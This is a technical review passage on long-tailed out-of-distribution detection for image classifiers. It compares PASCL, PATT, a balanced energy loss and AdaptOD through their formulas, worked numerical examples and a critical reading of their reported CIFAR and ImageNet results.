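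The full training loss is the OE loss, with weight 0.5 on its outlier term, plus $0.1\,L_c$. Wang and colleagues count the smaller half of the classes as tail, which on CIFAR10-LT means dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A random batch of 256 training images contains only about 18 images from these classes, and a truck has no other truck in its batch a little over a third of the time. Contrastive methods commonly add an altered copy of each image, which guarantees a positive but adds no information about how trucks differ.

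### A second branch for classification

Batch normalisation layers, which a ResNet has after every convolution, normalise each feature using its mean and standard deviation over the batch. At test time they use averages of these statistics stored during training. A network trained on ID images and outliers together stores averages for the mixture. Wang and colleagues argue that these averages suit detection but not classification, because the images to classify come from the ID data alone.

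Training therefore has two stages. The first stage trains the whole network on ID images and outliers with the loss above, for 200 epochs on the CIFAR sets. The second stage copies every batch normalisation layer and the final classification layer, freezes the rest of the network, and fine-tunes the copies for three epochs on ID images with the logit-adjusted loss. Each test image passes through the network twice, once with the original layers to get the OOD score and once with the copies to get the class label.

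This arrangement avoids the conflict between logit adjustment and OE described in the previous section, since no outliers appear in the second stage. Fine-tuning also can't change the AUROC or FPR95, because the detector never uses the copied layers. However, the arrangement requires a second forward pass. The two passes share almost no computation, because the first batch normalisation layer comes directly after the first convolution.

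On ImageNet-LT, Wang and colleagues compared different choices of layers to fine-tune:

| Fine-tuned layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 41.32 |
| Batch normalisation | 43.42 |
| Classification layer | 44.57 |
| Both | 45.49 |
| Whole network | 45.12 |

Fine-tuning the two kinds of layer works at least as well as fine-tuning everything, and it needs far less memory than a second full network. But the reported growth in model size, from 94.11 to 94.38 MB, is probably too small. These sizes match a ResNet50 with ten outputs, whereas with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, the copied classification layer alone has about two million weights, or 8 MB.

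### What each part of PASCL contributes

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of PASCL with SVHN as the OOD data because the method's gain is relatively large there. FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly rejected, and each result is given as the mean and standard deviation over six runs.

| Training | CIFAR10-LT: FPR95 | Accuracy | CIFAR100-LT: FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 16.15 ± 1.52 | 73.84 | 58.04 ± 4.82 | 39.04 |
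| OE + ordinary contrastive loss | 15.12 ± 3.07 | 75.03 | 59.10 ± 5.03 | 40.21 |
| Partial only | 15.31 ± 4.35 | 74.46 | 54.59 ± 3.34 | 40.24 |
| Asymmetric only | 15.57 ± 1.19 | 75.24 | 54.27 ± 3.69 | 40.00 |
| Partial and asymmetric | 12.18 ± 3.33 | 76.20 | 53.45 ± 3.60 | 40.33 |
| The same, with second branch | 12.18 ± 3.33 | 77.08 | 53.45 ± 3.60 | 43.10 |

On CIFAR10-LT, FPR95 falls clearly only with both restrictions. The drop from 16.15% to 12.18% is larger than either standard deviation, but the advantage over the ordinary contrastive loss (2.94 points) is smaller than the spread of either method. Six runs are too few to tell whether the restrictions cause that advantage. On CIFAR100-LT, each restriction alone gives most of the improvement, so only the CIFAR10-LT results support the claim that both are needed.

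A separate test varied the share of classes counted as tail and averaged the results over all six OOD sets. Counting every class as tail removes partiality and leaves only asymmetry. On CIFAR10-LT, this gave an FPR95 of 33.05% and an AUROC of 89.73%, compared with 32.63% and 91.10% when half the classes were counted as tail, as usual, and 35.21% and 89.45% for OE. Partiality therefore seems to matter for the overall ranking of images, which AUROC measures, but hardly at all for FPR95.

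On CIFAR100-LT, the contrastive loss raises accuracy from 39.04% to 40.33%, and the second branch raises it to 43.10%, so about two thirds of the gain comes from the branch. The ordinary contrastive loss already reaches 40.21%, so the two restrictions add only 0.12 points. In the same paper, adding logit adjustment directly to OE gave 42.06%, so keeping the tasks separate adds about one point over plain logit adjustment on this dataset. On CIFAR10-LT, the contrastive loss contributes more than the branch, adding 2.36 points compared with 0.88.

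Averaged over the six OOD sets, PASCL's detection gains are modest:

| ID dataset | AUROC: OE → PASCL | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 89.77 ± 0.27 → 90.99 ± 0.19 | 34.65 ± 0.46 → 33.36 ± 0.79 |
| CIFAR100-LT | 72.91 ± 0.68 → 73.32 ± 0.32 | 68.89 ± 1.07 → 67.44 ± 0.58 |
| ImageNet-LT | 66.33 → 68.00 | 88.22 → 87.53 |

The AUROC gain on CIFAR10-LT is several times the spread between runs. On CIFAR100-LT, the gain is 0.41 points, less than the standard deviation of OE alone, and all of it comes from SVHN. Over the other five OOD sets, the mean AUROC is 71.98% for OE and 71.95% for PASCL. The drop in FPR95 on CIFAR100-LT is somewhat more convincing, but SVHN accounts for about half of it.

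In 2025, *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* reran PASCL without its second branch. On CIFAR10-LT, PASCL still had a higher AUROC than OE (90.53% against 88.61%), but its FPR95 was no better (32.99% against 32.81%). On CIFAR100-LT, the small accuracy gain that Wang and colleagues attributed to the contrastive loss disappeared (39.95% against 39.99% for OE). PASCL's largest reported gain was in accuracy on the tail classes of ImageNet-LT. In the 2022 paper, it rose from 20.90% with OE to 36.26%, with head accuracy almost unchanged. In the 2025 runs, without the second branch, tail accuracy rose only from 27.28% to 29.51%. Most of PASCL's benefit for rare classes therefore appears to come from fine-tuning with logit adjustment.

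### PATT: class distributions instead of pairs

PASCL can only compare the tail images it has, and there are few of them. He, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace the images in the contrastive loss with a probability distribution for each class. Their method is called PATT, for "Prioritizing Attention to Tail". It assumes that the feature vectors of class $y$, scaled to length 1, follow a von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere:

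$$P(z \mid y) = Z_d(\kappa_y)\, e^{\kappa_y \mu_y^\top z}.$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the mean direction of the class, $\kappa_y$ measures how tightly its vectors cluster around that direction, and $Z_d$ is the constant that makes the density in $d$ dimensions integrate to 1. All ID classes together form a mixture, with each class weighted by its prior $\pi_y$, which is computed from class counts in the training data. *MARVEL* (2026), a method for medical images, also uses vMF distributions.

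Earlier work on long-tailed recognition had used Gaussian distributions in a similar way. A Gaussian requires a covariance matrix for each class. With the 512 features of a ResNet18, that matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and CIFAR10-LT has 50 truck images to estimate them from. A vMF distribution requires only a direction and one concentration parameter. It also does not depend on the length of the feature vectors, and He and colleagues expect this to reduce the bias between classes.

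One could draw many artificial feature vectors from these distributions and use them as positives and contrasts. He and colleagues instead work out what the loss becomes when the number of vectors goes to infinity. They start from a version of the supervised contrastive loss that averages over the positives inside the logarithm. As the batch grows, the share of class $j$ in it approaches $\pi_j$, and the sums over images become expected values. Apart from a constant, the loss for a feature vector $z$ of class $y$ is then

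$$-\log \frac{\pi_y\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{z^\top \tilde z_y/\tau}\big]}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{z^\top \tilde z_j/\tau}\big]},$$

where $\tilde z_j$ is a random vector from the distribution of class $j$. For a vMF distribution, each expected value has an exact formula. Multiplying the density by $e^{z^\top \tilde z_j/\tau}$ gives another function of the same shape, with $\tilde\kappa_j = \lVert \kappa_j\mu_j + z/\tau \rVert$ in place of $\kappa_j$, so the expected value is $R_j = Z_d(\kappa_j)/Z_d(\tilde\kappa_j)$. Substituting this gives the loss that PATT uses:

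$$L_{isac}(z,y) = -\log \frac{\pi_y R_y}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j R_j}.$$

The formula has the same structure as the logit-adjusted loss, with the logarithm of the expected value as the logit. In a three-dimensional example with only two classes, truck has 50 images and airplane has 5,000, both classes have $\kappa = 10$, and $\tau = 0.1$. A truck image has a similarity of 0.8 to the mean truck direction and 0.6 to the mean airplane direction. The logarithms of the expected values are 8.33 for truck and 7.31 for airplane, which favours truck. The loss would be 0.31 with equal priors but is 3.61 with the real ones, so training keeps pushing the truck image away from the airplane direction long after the push from a balanced loss would have weakened.

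The formula provides a stable comparison with every class at every training step, including classes that are missing from the batch. But the infinite number of pairs doesn't add information about trucks. The direction and concentration still come from 50 photographs, and a vMF distribution spreads its vectors evenly around the mean direction, however the real class varies.

PATT also differs from PASCL in its treatment of outliers. The sum in $L_{isac}$ runs only over ID classes, so the contrastive loss never pushes tail images away from outliers. PATT leaves that work to the OE term in its total loss, $L = L_{isac} + \alpha L_{tla} + \beta L_{out}$, where $L_{out}$ is the OE term and $L_{tla}$ is logit adjustment with a temperature $\varepsilon$:

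$$L_{tla}(z,y) = -\log \frac{\pi_y\, e^{f_y(z)/\varepsilon}}{\sum_{j} \pi_j\, e^{f_j(z)/\varepsilon}}.$$

On CIFAR, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.1$ and the temperature $\varepsilon = 0.7$. He and colleagues say that the temperature raises the confidence on ID images and so widens their distance from OOD images. The formula doesn't obviously do this, because dividing by 0.7 lets the network reach the same loss with logits 30% smaller, and the detection score at test time uses the undivided logits. On CIFAR100-LT, $\varepsilon = 0.7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.9$ gave nearly the same AUROC (76.25% and 76.09%), but accuracy was higher with 0.7 (50.07% compared with 48.45%). They don't report results for $\varepsilon = 1$, which would be ordinary logit adjustment.

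### Calibrating features at inference

The last part of PATT leaves the trained network alone and rescales its features, more strongly in some channels than in others. For each channel $m$ of the last feature layer, He and colleagues measure how much it contributes to the logit of a class:

$$I^m(z_i) = \frac{\partial f_{y_i}(z_i)}{\partial z_i^m}\, z_i^m .$$

If the classification layer is linear, this is the channel's value times its weight for that class. They compute it for a class-balanced subset of the ID training images and for auxiliary outliers, using the true class for the former and the predicted class for the latter. The contributions then combine into one weight per channel:

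$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{\pi_j}\Big(\sum_{i \in ID_j} I(z_i) - \sum_{i \in out_j} I(z_i)\Big),$$

where $N$ is the total number of images used. A channel gets a high weight if it supports correct predictions, especially for rare classes, and a low weight if it supports predictions on outliers. After rescaling $A$ to the range from 0 to 2, PATT multiplies the features of every test image by it, channel by channel, and computes both the class label and the energy score from the result.

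For example, suppose calibration multiplies two channels by 1.5 and 0.5, and the truck logit is the first channel plus half of the second. A truck with features (2, 1) has a truck logit of 2.5 before calibration and 3.25 after it. For an outlier with features (0.5, 3), the truck logit falls from 2.0 to 1.5, so the difference between the two inputs grows from 0.5 to 1.75.

Dividing by $\pi_j$ gives tail classes more weight in both sums. On CIFAR10-LT, an outlier that the network labels "truck" gets 100 times the weight of one it labels "airplane". This is an odd choice for the outliers, because most of the OOD images that detectors miss receive head-class labels, and outliers with those labels get the least weight.

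He and colleagues compared channel weights ranging from 0 to 2 with weights ranging from 0 to 1 on CIFAR10-LT. AUROC was 91.62% with the wider range and 89.66% with the narrower one, and accuracy was the same. They explain that the wider range can strengthen useful channels as well as weaken others. If the rescaling is linear, though, the wider weights are twice the narrower ones, and no channel gains relative to another. Doubling all features mainly changes the scale of the logits, which affects energy but not the predicted class. The narrower range gave a lower AUROC than no calibration (91.06%), so at least part of calibration's effect on detection depends on scale.

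### PATT's results and where they come from

| ID dataset | AUROC: PASCL → PATT | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | 90.99 → 91.62 | 33.36 → 29.89 | 77.08 → 84.77 |
| CIFAR100-LT | 73.32 → 76.25 | 67.44 → 62.94 | 43.10 → 50.07 |
| ImageNet-LT | 68.00 → 74.13 | 87.53 → 80.57 | 45.49 → 55.14 |

PATT's accuracy is seven to ten points higher than PASCL's on all three datasets, and its detection is better too. On CIFAR100-LT, the detection gain again comes mostly from SVHN, where PATT cuts FPR95 from 53.45% to 32.12%. The average reduction on the other five OOD sets is only 1.1 points. On ImageNet-LT, more than half of the AUROC gain comes from using the energy score. With maximum softmax probability, PATT's AUROC is 70.72%, still 2.72 points above PASCL's.

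The ablation adds the parts one at a time and in combination. Rows without the vMF loss use ordinary supervised contrastive learning.

| Parts of PATT | CIFAR10-LT: AUROC | Accuracy | CIFAR100-LT: AUROC | Accuracy | ImageNet-LT: AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.21 | 78.10 | 71.70 | 44.68 | 67.87 | 45.13 |
| vMF loss | 74.10 | 79.55 | 74.43 | 45.49 | 68.39 | 48.77 |
| Logit adjustment | 84.70 | 81.11 | 72.10 | 49.01 | 72.74 | 50.27 |
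| Calibration | 79.75 | 79.55 | 72.95 | 44.90 | 72.07 | 46.17 |
| vMF loss + logit adjustment | 91.06 | 82.09 | 75.48 | 49.56 | 73.77 | 55.06 |
| All three | 91.62 | 84.77 | 76.25 | 50.07 | 74.13 | 55.14 |

The model in the first row has none of PATT's own parts, yet it is already more accurate than PASCL on the two CIFAR sets. Some of PATT's accuracy gain over PASCL may therefore come from the training recipe, since He and colleagues train with RandAugment, which applies random image changes, and copy most of PASCL's results from the 2022 paper. The first row's AUROC on CIFAR10-LT is implausibly low for a model trained on outliers, since OE alone reaches 89.77%. PATT's gain there is about two points over OE, compared with 20 over the first row.

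Logit adjustment explains most of the accuracy gain on CIFAR100-LT, and it works best together with a contrastive loss. Peng, Yu and colleagues (*VMF-GOS*, 2026) found the same pattern with a related vMF loss and artificial outliers. On CIFAR10-LT, the same temperature-scaled logit adjustment raised accuracy by only 0.44 points on its own, but by 5.16 points when added to their contrastive loss. A plausible reason is that correcting the classifier for class size helps more when the features already separate the rare classes.

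Adding calibration to the other two parts raises AUROC by 0.4 to 0.8 points, about as much as the spread between runs (0.5 points on CIFAR10-LT and 0.9 on CIFAR100-LT). Its clearest effect is on tail accuracy, which rises from 70.00% to 79.67% on CIFAR10-LT and from 27.12% to 31.03% on CIFAR100-LT. When He and colleagues replaced calibration with post-hoc logit adjustment, accuracy on CIFAR100-LT fell from 49.56% to 41.18%. They conclude that class priors alone summarise the training data too crudely. But the training loss had already corrected for class size, so a second correction would probably overshoot.

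### Does better detection cost accuracy?

He and colleagues propose PATT to address a trade-off between detection and classification accuracy. They argue that earlier methods balance the classes by weakening what the network learns about head classes, which improves detection but lowers classification accuracy. As evidence, they show that PASCL and EAT (Wei and colleagues' method) have lower head-class accuracy on ImageNet-LT than a classifier trained with cross-entropy alone.

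That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PASCL's contrastive loss, because PASCL also includes OE. PASCL's head accuracy is slightly higher than OE's on ImageNet-LT. Udayangani and colleagues report that it is 1.2 points higher on CIFAR10-LT (86.12% against 84.92%) and 1.5 points lower on CIFAR100-LT (59.50% against 60.98%). These results give little sign that PASCL sacrifices head accuracy.

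The claim that PATT improves head and tail accuracy evenly is also hard to check. On ImageNet-LT, He and colleagues report 69.72% for head classes and 34.19% for tail classes. In the original results for OE, PASCL and EAT, the head and tail figures average to the overall accuracy, as they should if each group has half the classes. PATT's figures average to 51.96%, but its overall accuracy is 55.14%, so its groups may be different.

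PATT also has a trade-off between detection and classification accuracy. When He and colleagues varied the loss weights, the setting with the best AUROC (77.28%) had the lowest accuracy (47.24%). They chose the setting with the best accuracy (50.07%), which had an AUROC of 76.25%.

Training on outliers seems a more likely cause of the drop in accuracy. In *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, Peng, Chen and Gu (2026) tested PATT with and without auxiliary outliers. Without them, accuracy was about three points higher on both CIFAR sets (83.01% against 79.86%, and 51.33% against 48.22%). On ImageNet-100-LT, it was 4.1 points lower, so training on outliers doesn't always reduce accuracy.

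The same study compared PATT and PASCL, both trained without outliers, to a plain classifier trained with cross-entropy and logit adjustment. All three used the energy score. The OOD sets differ from those in the earlier papers, so only comparisons within the table are reliable.

| Training without outliers | CIFAR10-LT: AUROC | Accuracy | CIFAR100-LT: AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATT | 90.17 | 83.01 | 80.29 | 51.33 |
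| PASCL | 87.08 | 85.78 | 76.20 | 50.88 |
| Plain classifier | 85.06 | 84.09 | 73.44 | 51.91 |

PATT detects best on both CIFAR datasets, but neither method is consistently more accurate than the plain classifier. On these datasets, logit adjustment alone apparently matches the accuracy of the more elaborate methods when outliers are absent. But on ImageNet-100-LT, where Peng, Chen and Gu used a score based on distances to the class means, PASCL did best, with an AUROC of 88.26% and an accuracy of 66.30%, compared with 80.04% and 55.60% for PATT and 63.47% and 46.40% for the plain classifier.

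## Energy losses weighted by class frequency

PASCL and PATT both train with OE. OE and the energy loss with two margins treat every outlier alike, but the outliers that detectors wrongly accept are mostly classified into head classes. *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Choi, Jeong and Choi, 2023) proposes an energy loss that applies stronger regularization to outliers that resemble head classes.

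### Weighting outliers by the class they resemble

Choi and colleagues start with a classifier trained only on ID images. They run it on 300,000 auxiliary outliers and count how many it assigns to each class. If $N_i$ outliers get label $i$, the class prior of the outliers is

$$P(i \mid o) = \frac{N_i}{N_1 + \dots + N_k}.$$

The distribution of outliers across predicted classes can differ from the training-data prior used in logit adjustment, because the model can assign many outliers to a small class if the outlier set contains many inputs that resemble that class.

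The next step is to fine-tune the classifier for 20 epochs on ID images and 30,000 of the outliers. Each outlier $x$ gets a number $Z$, the sum over classes of the outlier prior times the predicted probability:

$$Z_\gamma(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j(x)\, P_\gamma(j \mid o), \qquad P_\gamma(j \mid o) = \frac{P(j \mid o)^\gamma}{\sum_i P(i \mid o)^\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the prior matters. With $\gamma = 1$ the prior is unchanged, with $\gamma = 0$ every outlier has $Z = 1/k$, and a negative $\gamma$ reverses the prior's ranking of the classes.

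$Z$ enters the loss twice. It raises the energy margin that the outlier has to reach, and it multiplies the outlier's loss:

$$L_{out} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{out}}\Big[ Z_\gamma(x)\, \max\big(0,\; m_{out} + \alpha Z_\gamma(x) - E(x)\big)^2 \Big].$$

The term for ID images is the same as in the plain energy loss. On the CIFAR datasets, $\alpha$ equals the number of classes, $\gamma$ is 0.75 for long-tailed data, and $m_{out}$ is −5.

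Suppose there are three classes with an outlier prior of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and take $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 3$. Two outliers both have an energy of −6, which is too low:

| | Resembles the common class | Resembles the rarest class |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probabilities | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
| $Z$ | 0.56 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.59 | 0.07 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.17 |
| Margin, $-5 + 3Z$ | −3.23 | −4.49 |
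| Plain energy loss | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced energy loss | 4.53 | 0.39 |

With $Z$ held fixed, the loss pushes the energy up about six times as strongly for the outlier that resembles the common class. This also affects classification, because $\partial E/\partial f_j = -p_j$, so raising an outlier's energy mostly lowers the logit of the class it resembles. The balanced loss therefore mainly lowers the logits of classes that attract many outliers, which are usually the head classes when the training data are long-tailed.

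### A sign error in the printed loss

Choi and colleagues print the outlier term as $\max(0, E(x) - m_{out} - \alpha Z_\gamma)^2 Z_\gamma$, with the opposite sign inside the hinge from the formula given here. In their printed version, the first outlier in the example would have no loss at an energy of −6, where it looks like an ID image, and a loss of 2.93 at −1, where it should be, so training would lower the energy of outliers.

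The printed ID and outlier terms push energy in the same direction, so redefining energy with the opposite sign wouldn't fix the problem. The printed version also contradicts the paper's description, in which a larger $Z$ increases the loss. This looks like a typesetting error rather than a different method, because the same reversal appears where the paper restates the plain energy loss, and a detector trained with the reversed term could hardly have produced the reported results.

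The original loss of Liu and colleagues has $m_{out} - E(x)$ inside the outlier hinge, and so does the classification code in pytorch-ood. That library implements only the plain loss, but adding $\alpha Z$ to the margin and multiplying by $Z$ gives the balanced version. Its code for segmentation (labelling every pixel) shouldn't be reused this way, because it subtracts the logits from the margin before computing the energy, which lowers an outlier's lowest logit instead of raising its energy.

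### How much the balancing contributes

Choi and colleagues compare their loss with OE and the plain energy loss, each trained from scratch and also fine-tuned. The from-scratch results come from Wang and colleagues' 2022 benchmark, so FPR95 should again be the share of ID images wrongly rejected.

| Training | CIFAR10-LT: AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy | CIFAR100-LT: AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
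| ID images only, energy score | 75.93 | 61.00 | 69.83 | 63.22 | 81.12 | 38.74 |
| OE, from scratch | 89.77 | 34.65 | 73.84 | 72.91 | 68.89 | 39.04 |
| OE, fine-tuned | 85.04 | 51.74 | 69.79 | 68.68 | 76.73 | 38.93 |
| Plain energy loss, from scratch | 89.31 | 40.88 | 74.68 | 71.10 | 71.78 | 39.05 |
| Plain energy loss, fine-tuned | 91.92 | 33.79 | 74.53 | 76.40 | 64.54 | 40.65 |
| Balanced energy loss, fine-tuned | 92.56 | 30.60 | 76.22 | 77.75 | 61.15 | 41.05 |

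On both datasets, fine-tuning accounts for about 80% of the AUROC gain over the 2022 energy baseline, and balancing accounts for the other 20%. Balancing contributes somewhat more on FPR95, accounting for nearly a third of the improvement.

Fine-tuning made OE four to five points worse in AUROC, but it may suit the energy loss because of the margins. In an untrained network with logits near zero, a CIFAR10-LT image has an energy of about $-\log 10 \approx -2.3$, while the ID margin is −23. With its weight of 0.1, the hinge term would start at about 43, compared with 2.3 for the classification loss. If the from-scratch runs used similar margins, their early training mostly made the logits larger.

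The gain from balancing is small but probably real. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (Miao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists the same AUROCs for the two fine-tuned energy losses, with spreads of 0.30 and 0.40 points on CIFAR10-LT and 0.86 and 0.77 on CIFAR100-LT. If these spreads are standard deviations over six runs, the gains of 0.64 points on CIFAR10-LT and 1.35 on CIFAR100-LT are each about three standard errors.

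Balancing doesn't help with every kind of OOD input. With CIFAR100-LT as ID data, it cut FPR95 on SVHN from 42.27% to 33.79%. But on CIFAR-10, the OOD set most like the ID data, FPR95 rose from 82.60% to 85.16% and AUROC fell from 61.15% to 59.40%.

Choi and colleagues also report that accuracy reaches 81.37% on CIFAR10-LT and 45.66% on CIFAR100-LT after adding PASCL's second stage. These are 4.3 and 2.6 points higher than PASCL itself.

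### Testing the prior

Using $Z$ only as a weight lowered FPR95 on CIFAR10-LT from 33.79% to 31.00%, and using it only in the margin lowered it to 32.44%. Using it in both gave 30.60%. The ranking is the same on CIFAR100-LT, so the weight accounts for most of the improvement.

The exponent test varies how strongly the prior counts. These are the results on CIFAR10-LT:

| $\gamma$ | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
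|---|---|---|---|
| Plain energy loss | 91.92 | 33.79 | 74.53 |
| 0.10 | 92.01 | 32.80 | 75.03 |
| 0.25 | 92.16 | 31.83 | 75.23 |
| 0.50 | 92.44 | 30.81 | 75.92 |
| 0.75 | 92.56 | 30.60 | 76.22 |
| 1.00 | 92.45 | 31.86 | 74.85 |
| 1.25 | 92.33 | 32.60 | 72.38 |
| −0.75 (inverted prior) | 90.75 | 39.82 | 64.24 |

Inverting the prior worsens detection and lowers accuracy by ten points. This fits the effect on the logits, because the loss then mainly penalizes the classes that attract few outliers. The result is strong evidence that the direction of the weighting matters, although inverting the prior also shrinks $Z$ for most outliers and so weakens the outlier term overall. A randomly shuffled prior would have been a cleaner control.

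Some of the gain may come from a uniform shift in the margins instead of the class weighting. At $\gamma = 0.10$, a class with seven times as many outliers as another gets only 1.2 times the weight, yet FPR95 already falls by about a third of the full drop. The prior is then almost uniform, so $\alpha Z$ is close to 1 for every outlier, and the balanced loss raises every margin by about 1 compared with the plain loss. Testing the plain loss with its margin at −4 instead of −5 would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't include this test.

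On balanced CIFAR, the new loss barely changes AUROC, which goes from 96.77% to 96.83% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.84% to 85.85% on CIFAR-100, and accuracy falls slightly on both. The exponent there is only 0.025, so the prior has little effect. With WideResNet-40-2, AUROC rises by 0.41 points on CIFAR10-LT and 0.96 points on CIFAR100-LT, similar to the gains with ResNet18, although accuracy on CIFAR100-LT falls by half a point.

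The effect is larger on road scenes, where the task is to find unknown objects pixel by pixel. Choi and colleagues paste objects from the COCO photo collection into street images and count how often a trained model assigns the pasted pixels to each of 19 street classes. Road is among the classes it assigns most often. They then replace the plain energy loss in PEBAL, an existing method for this task, with their weighted loss. On the Lost & Found test set of the Fishyscapes benchmark, average precision rises from 44.17% to 51.83%, and the false positive rate falls from 7.58% to 3.76%.

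On Road Anomaly, a different test set, the false positive rate improves from 44.58% to 41.54%, but average precision drops from 45.10% to 43.58%. The best exponent for road scenes is 3, much higher than for CIFAR. Inverting the prior also does far more harm on road scenes, raising the false positive rate on the Lost & Found validation set from 8.21% to 31.28%.

### Energy differences between known classes

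The balanced loss changes only the outlier term and uses the same ID margin for every class. But the energies of ID images also depend on class size. Chen, Wu and Yan (2025), in *Regularizing Energy Among Training Samples for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained a ResNet-32 on the long-tailed CIFAR sets and averaged the energy within each class. Larger classes tended to have lower mean energy (correlation −0.74 on CIFAR10-LT and −0.60 on CIFAR100-LT). If all classes share one energy threshold, images from rare classes are therefore closer to being rejected.

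Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because softmax probabilities don't depend on the overall level of the logits. Some remedies for long-tailed classification correct it as a side effect. LDAM, a loss that enforces a wider margin between the true logit and the others for rare classes, brought the correlations to −0.26 and 0.16. Chen and colleagues conclude that margins and re-weighting both implicitly regularise energy among ID images.

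Their derivation starts from the classification loss, which equals $-f_y(x) - E(x)$. Adding an energy term with coefficient $\beta$ gives

$$-f_y(x) - (1-\beta)\,E(x),$$

and the gradients with respect to the logits become

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_y} = (1-\beta)\Big(p_y - \frac{1}{1-\beta}\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial f_j} = (1-\beta)\,p_j \quad (j \neq y).$$

The factor $1-\beta$ weights the image, and $1/(1-\beta)$ replaces the usual target probability of 1. When $\beta = 0.2$ and the true class has a probability of 0.9, the gradient on the true logit goes from −0.10 to −0.28, while the gradients on the other logits shrink by a fifth. The gradient on the true logit would reach zero only at a probability of 1.25, which is impossible, so the logit keeps growing, as it would with a wider margin.

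Algebraically, a positive $\beta$ widens the margin but lowers the image's weight, whereas re-weighting raises the weight of rare classes. An energy term therefore combines margin and weight in a particular way and doesn't reproduce ordinary re-weighting. For re-weighting, Chen and colleagues argue instead that a model assigns lower energy to images it trains on more often. This is plausible, but their measurements cover only LDAM.

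They also turn the idea into a method that estimates, for each training image, whether lowering its energy would reduce the loss on validation images. On CIFAR10-LT, five epochs of this method raised the accuracy of a plain classifier from 70.36% to 75.83%, and that of LDAM with delayed re-weighting from 77.16% to 78.37%. On CIFAR100-LT the gains were about one point. The main experiments concern classification, so they don't test whether more equal energies improve OOD detection.

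### AdaptOD: normalising energy within the batch

A year earlier, Miao and colleagues based a detector on more equal energies. Their method, AdaptOD, combines a new training loss with an update at test time. It uses $G(x) = \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$, which equals $e^{-E(x)}$ and is therefore high for ID images.

The loss compares images within each class. For a batch of ID images and outliers, every $e^{f_j(x)}$ is divided by the total for class $j$ over the whole batch:

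$$F_j(x_i) = \frac{e^{f_j(x_i)}}{\sum_{x \in \text{batch}} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Softmax makes the classes of one image sum to 1, whereas this makes the images of one batch sum to 1 for each class. An invented batch of three images shows the effect:

| | $e^f$ for airplane, truck | $G$ | $F$ for airplane, truck | Sum of $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 90, 1 | 91 | 0.90, 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Truck | 5, 8 | 13 | 0.05, 0.80 | 0.85 |
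| Outlier | 5, 1 | 6 | 0.05, 0.10 | 0.15 |

Before normalisation, the airplane's total is seven times the truck's, and the truck's is only about twice the outlier's. After normalisation, the two known images have nearly equal totals, and the truck's is almost six times the outlier's. Adding the same amount to every airplane logit in the batch wouldn't change $F$, so generally high logits give a class no advantage.

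Two losses use these values. The class-wise loss adds up $F_j$ over the ID images and over the outliers, giving $C_j^{in}$ and $C_j^{out}$, and pushes them towards 1 and 0:

$$L_C = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \Big[\big(1 - C_j^{in}\big)^2 + \big(C_j^{out}\big)^2\Big] = 2\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(C_j^{out}\big)^2.$$

The two terms are equal because $C_j^{in} + C_j^{out} = 1$. A batch of 128 ID images often contains no truck. The loss still works in that case by comparing the truck logits of the other ID images with those of the outliers.

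The sample-wise loss adds up $F_j$ over the classes for each image, giving $S(x)$, and pushes it towards $k/b$ for ID images, where $b$ is the number of ID images in the batch, and towards 0 for outliers:

$$L_S = \mathbb{E}_{in}\big[\max(0,\, k/b - S(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{out}\big[S(x)^2\big].$$

All ID images have the same target, regardless of class size. The number of classes and the batch size determine the targets, so nobody has to tune energy margins for each dataset.

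### Updating the outlier statistics at test time

Auxiliary outliers may not resemble the unknown inputs a detector meets in use. Miao and colleagues found that even the six usual OOD test sets have clearly different energy distributions under a model trained on CIFAR100-LT. AdaptOD therefore keeps a vector $P$ with one entry per class, which starts as the mean of $e^{f(x)}$ over the auxiliary outliers. When a test input has $G(x)$ below a threshold $R$, the method judges it OOD and adds it to a running average:

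$$P \leftarrow \frac{M P + e^{f(x)}}{M + 1}, \qquad R = \mu_{in} - 3\sigma_{in},$$

where $M$ counts the inputs judged OOD so far, and $\mu_{in}$ and $\sigma_{in}$ are the mean and standard deviation of $G$ over the ID training images. The final score divides each class's contribution by its entry in $P$:

$$G^P(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{f_j(x)}}{1 + P_j}.$$

A low $G^P$ indicates an OOD input. Suppose $P$ is 9 for airplane and 1 for truck because most unknowns look a little like airplanes. A truck image with $e^f = (10, 20)$ and an unknown image with $e^f = (30, 1)$ have almost the same $G$ (30 and 31). After the division they score 11 and 3.5, so the detector can separate them. The network's weights stay fixed, and the method stores only $P$ and $M$.

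AUROC shows how much the loss and the update each contribute. In this table, COCL stands for calibrated outlier class learning, the 2023 method by some of the same researchers.

| Method | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain energy loss | 91.92 | 76.40 | 69.43 |
| Balanced energy loss | 92.56 | 77.75 | 71.16 |
| COCL | 93.28 | 78.25 | 71.85 |
| AdaptOD's loss, no update | 92.77 | 77.92 | 72.04 |
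| Balanced energy loss + update | 93.77 | 79.45 | 73.12 |
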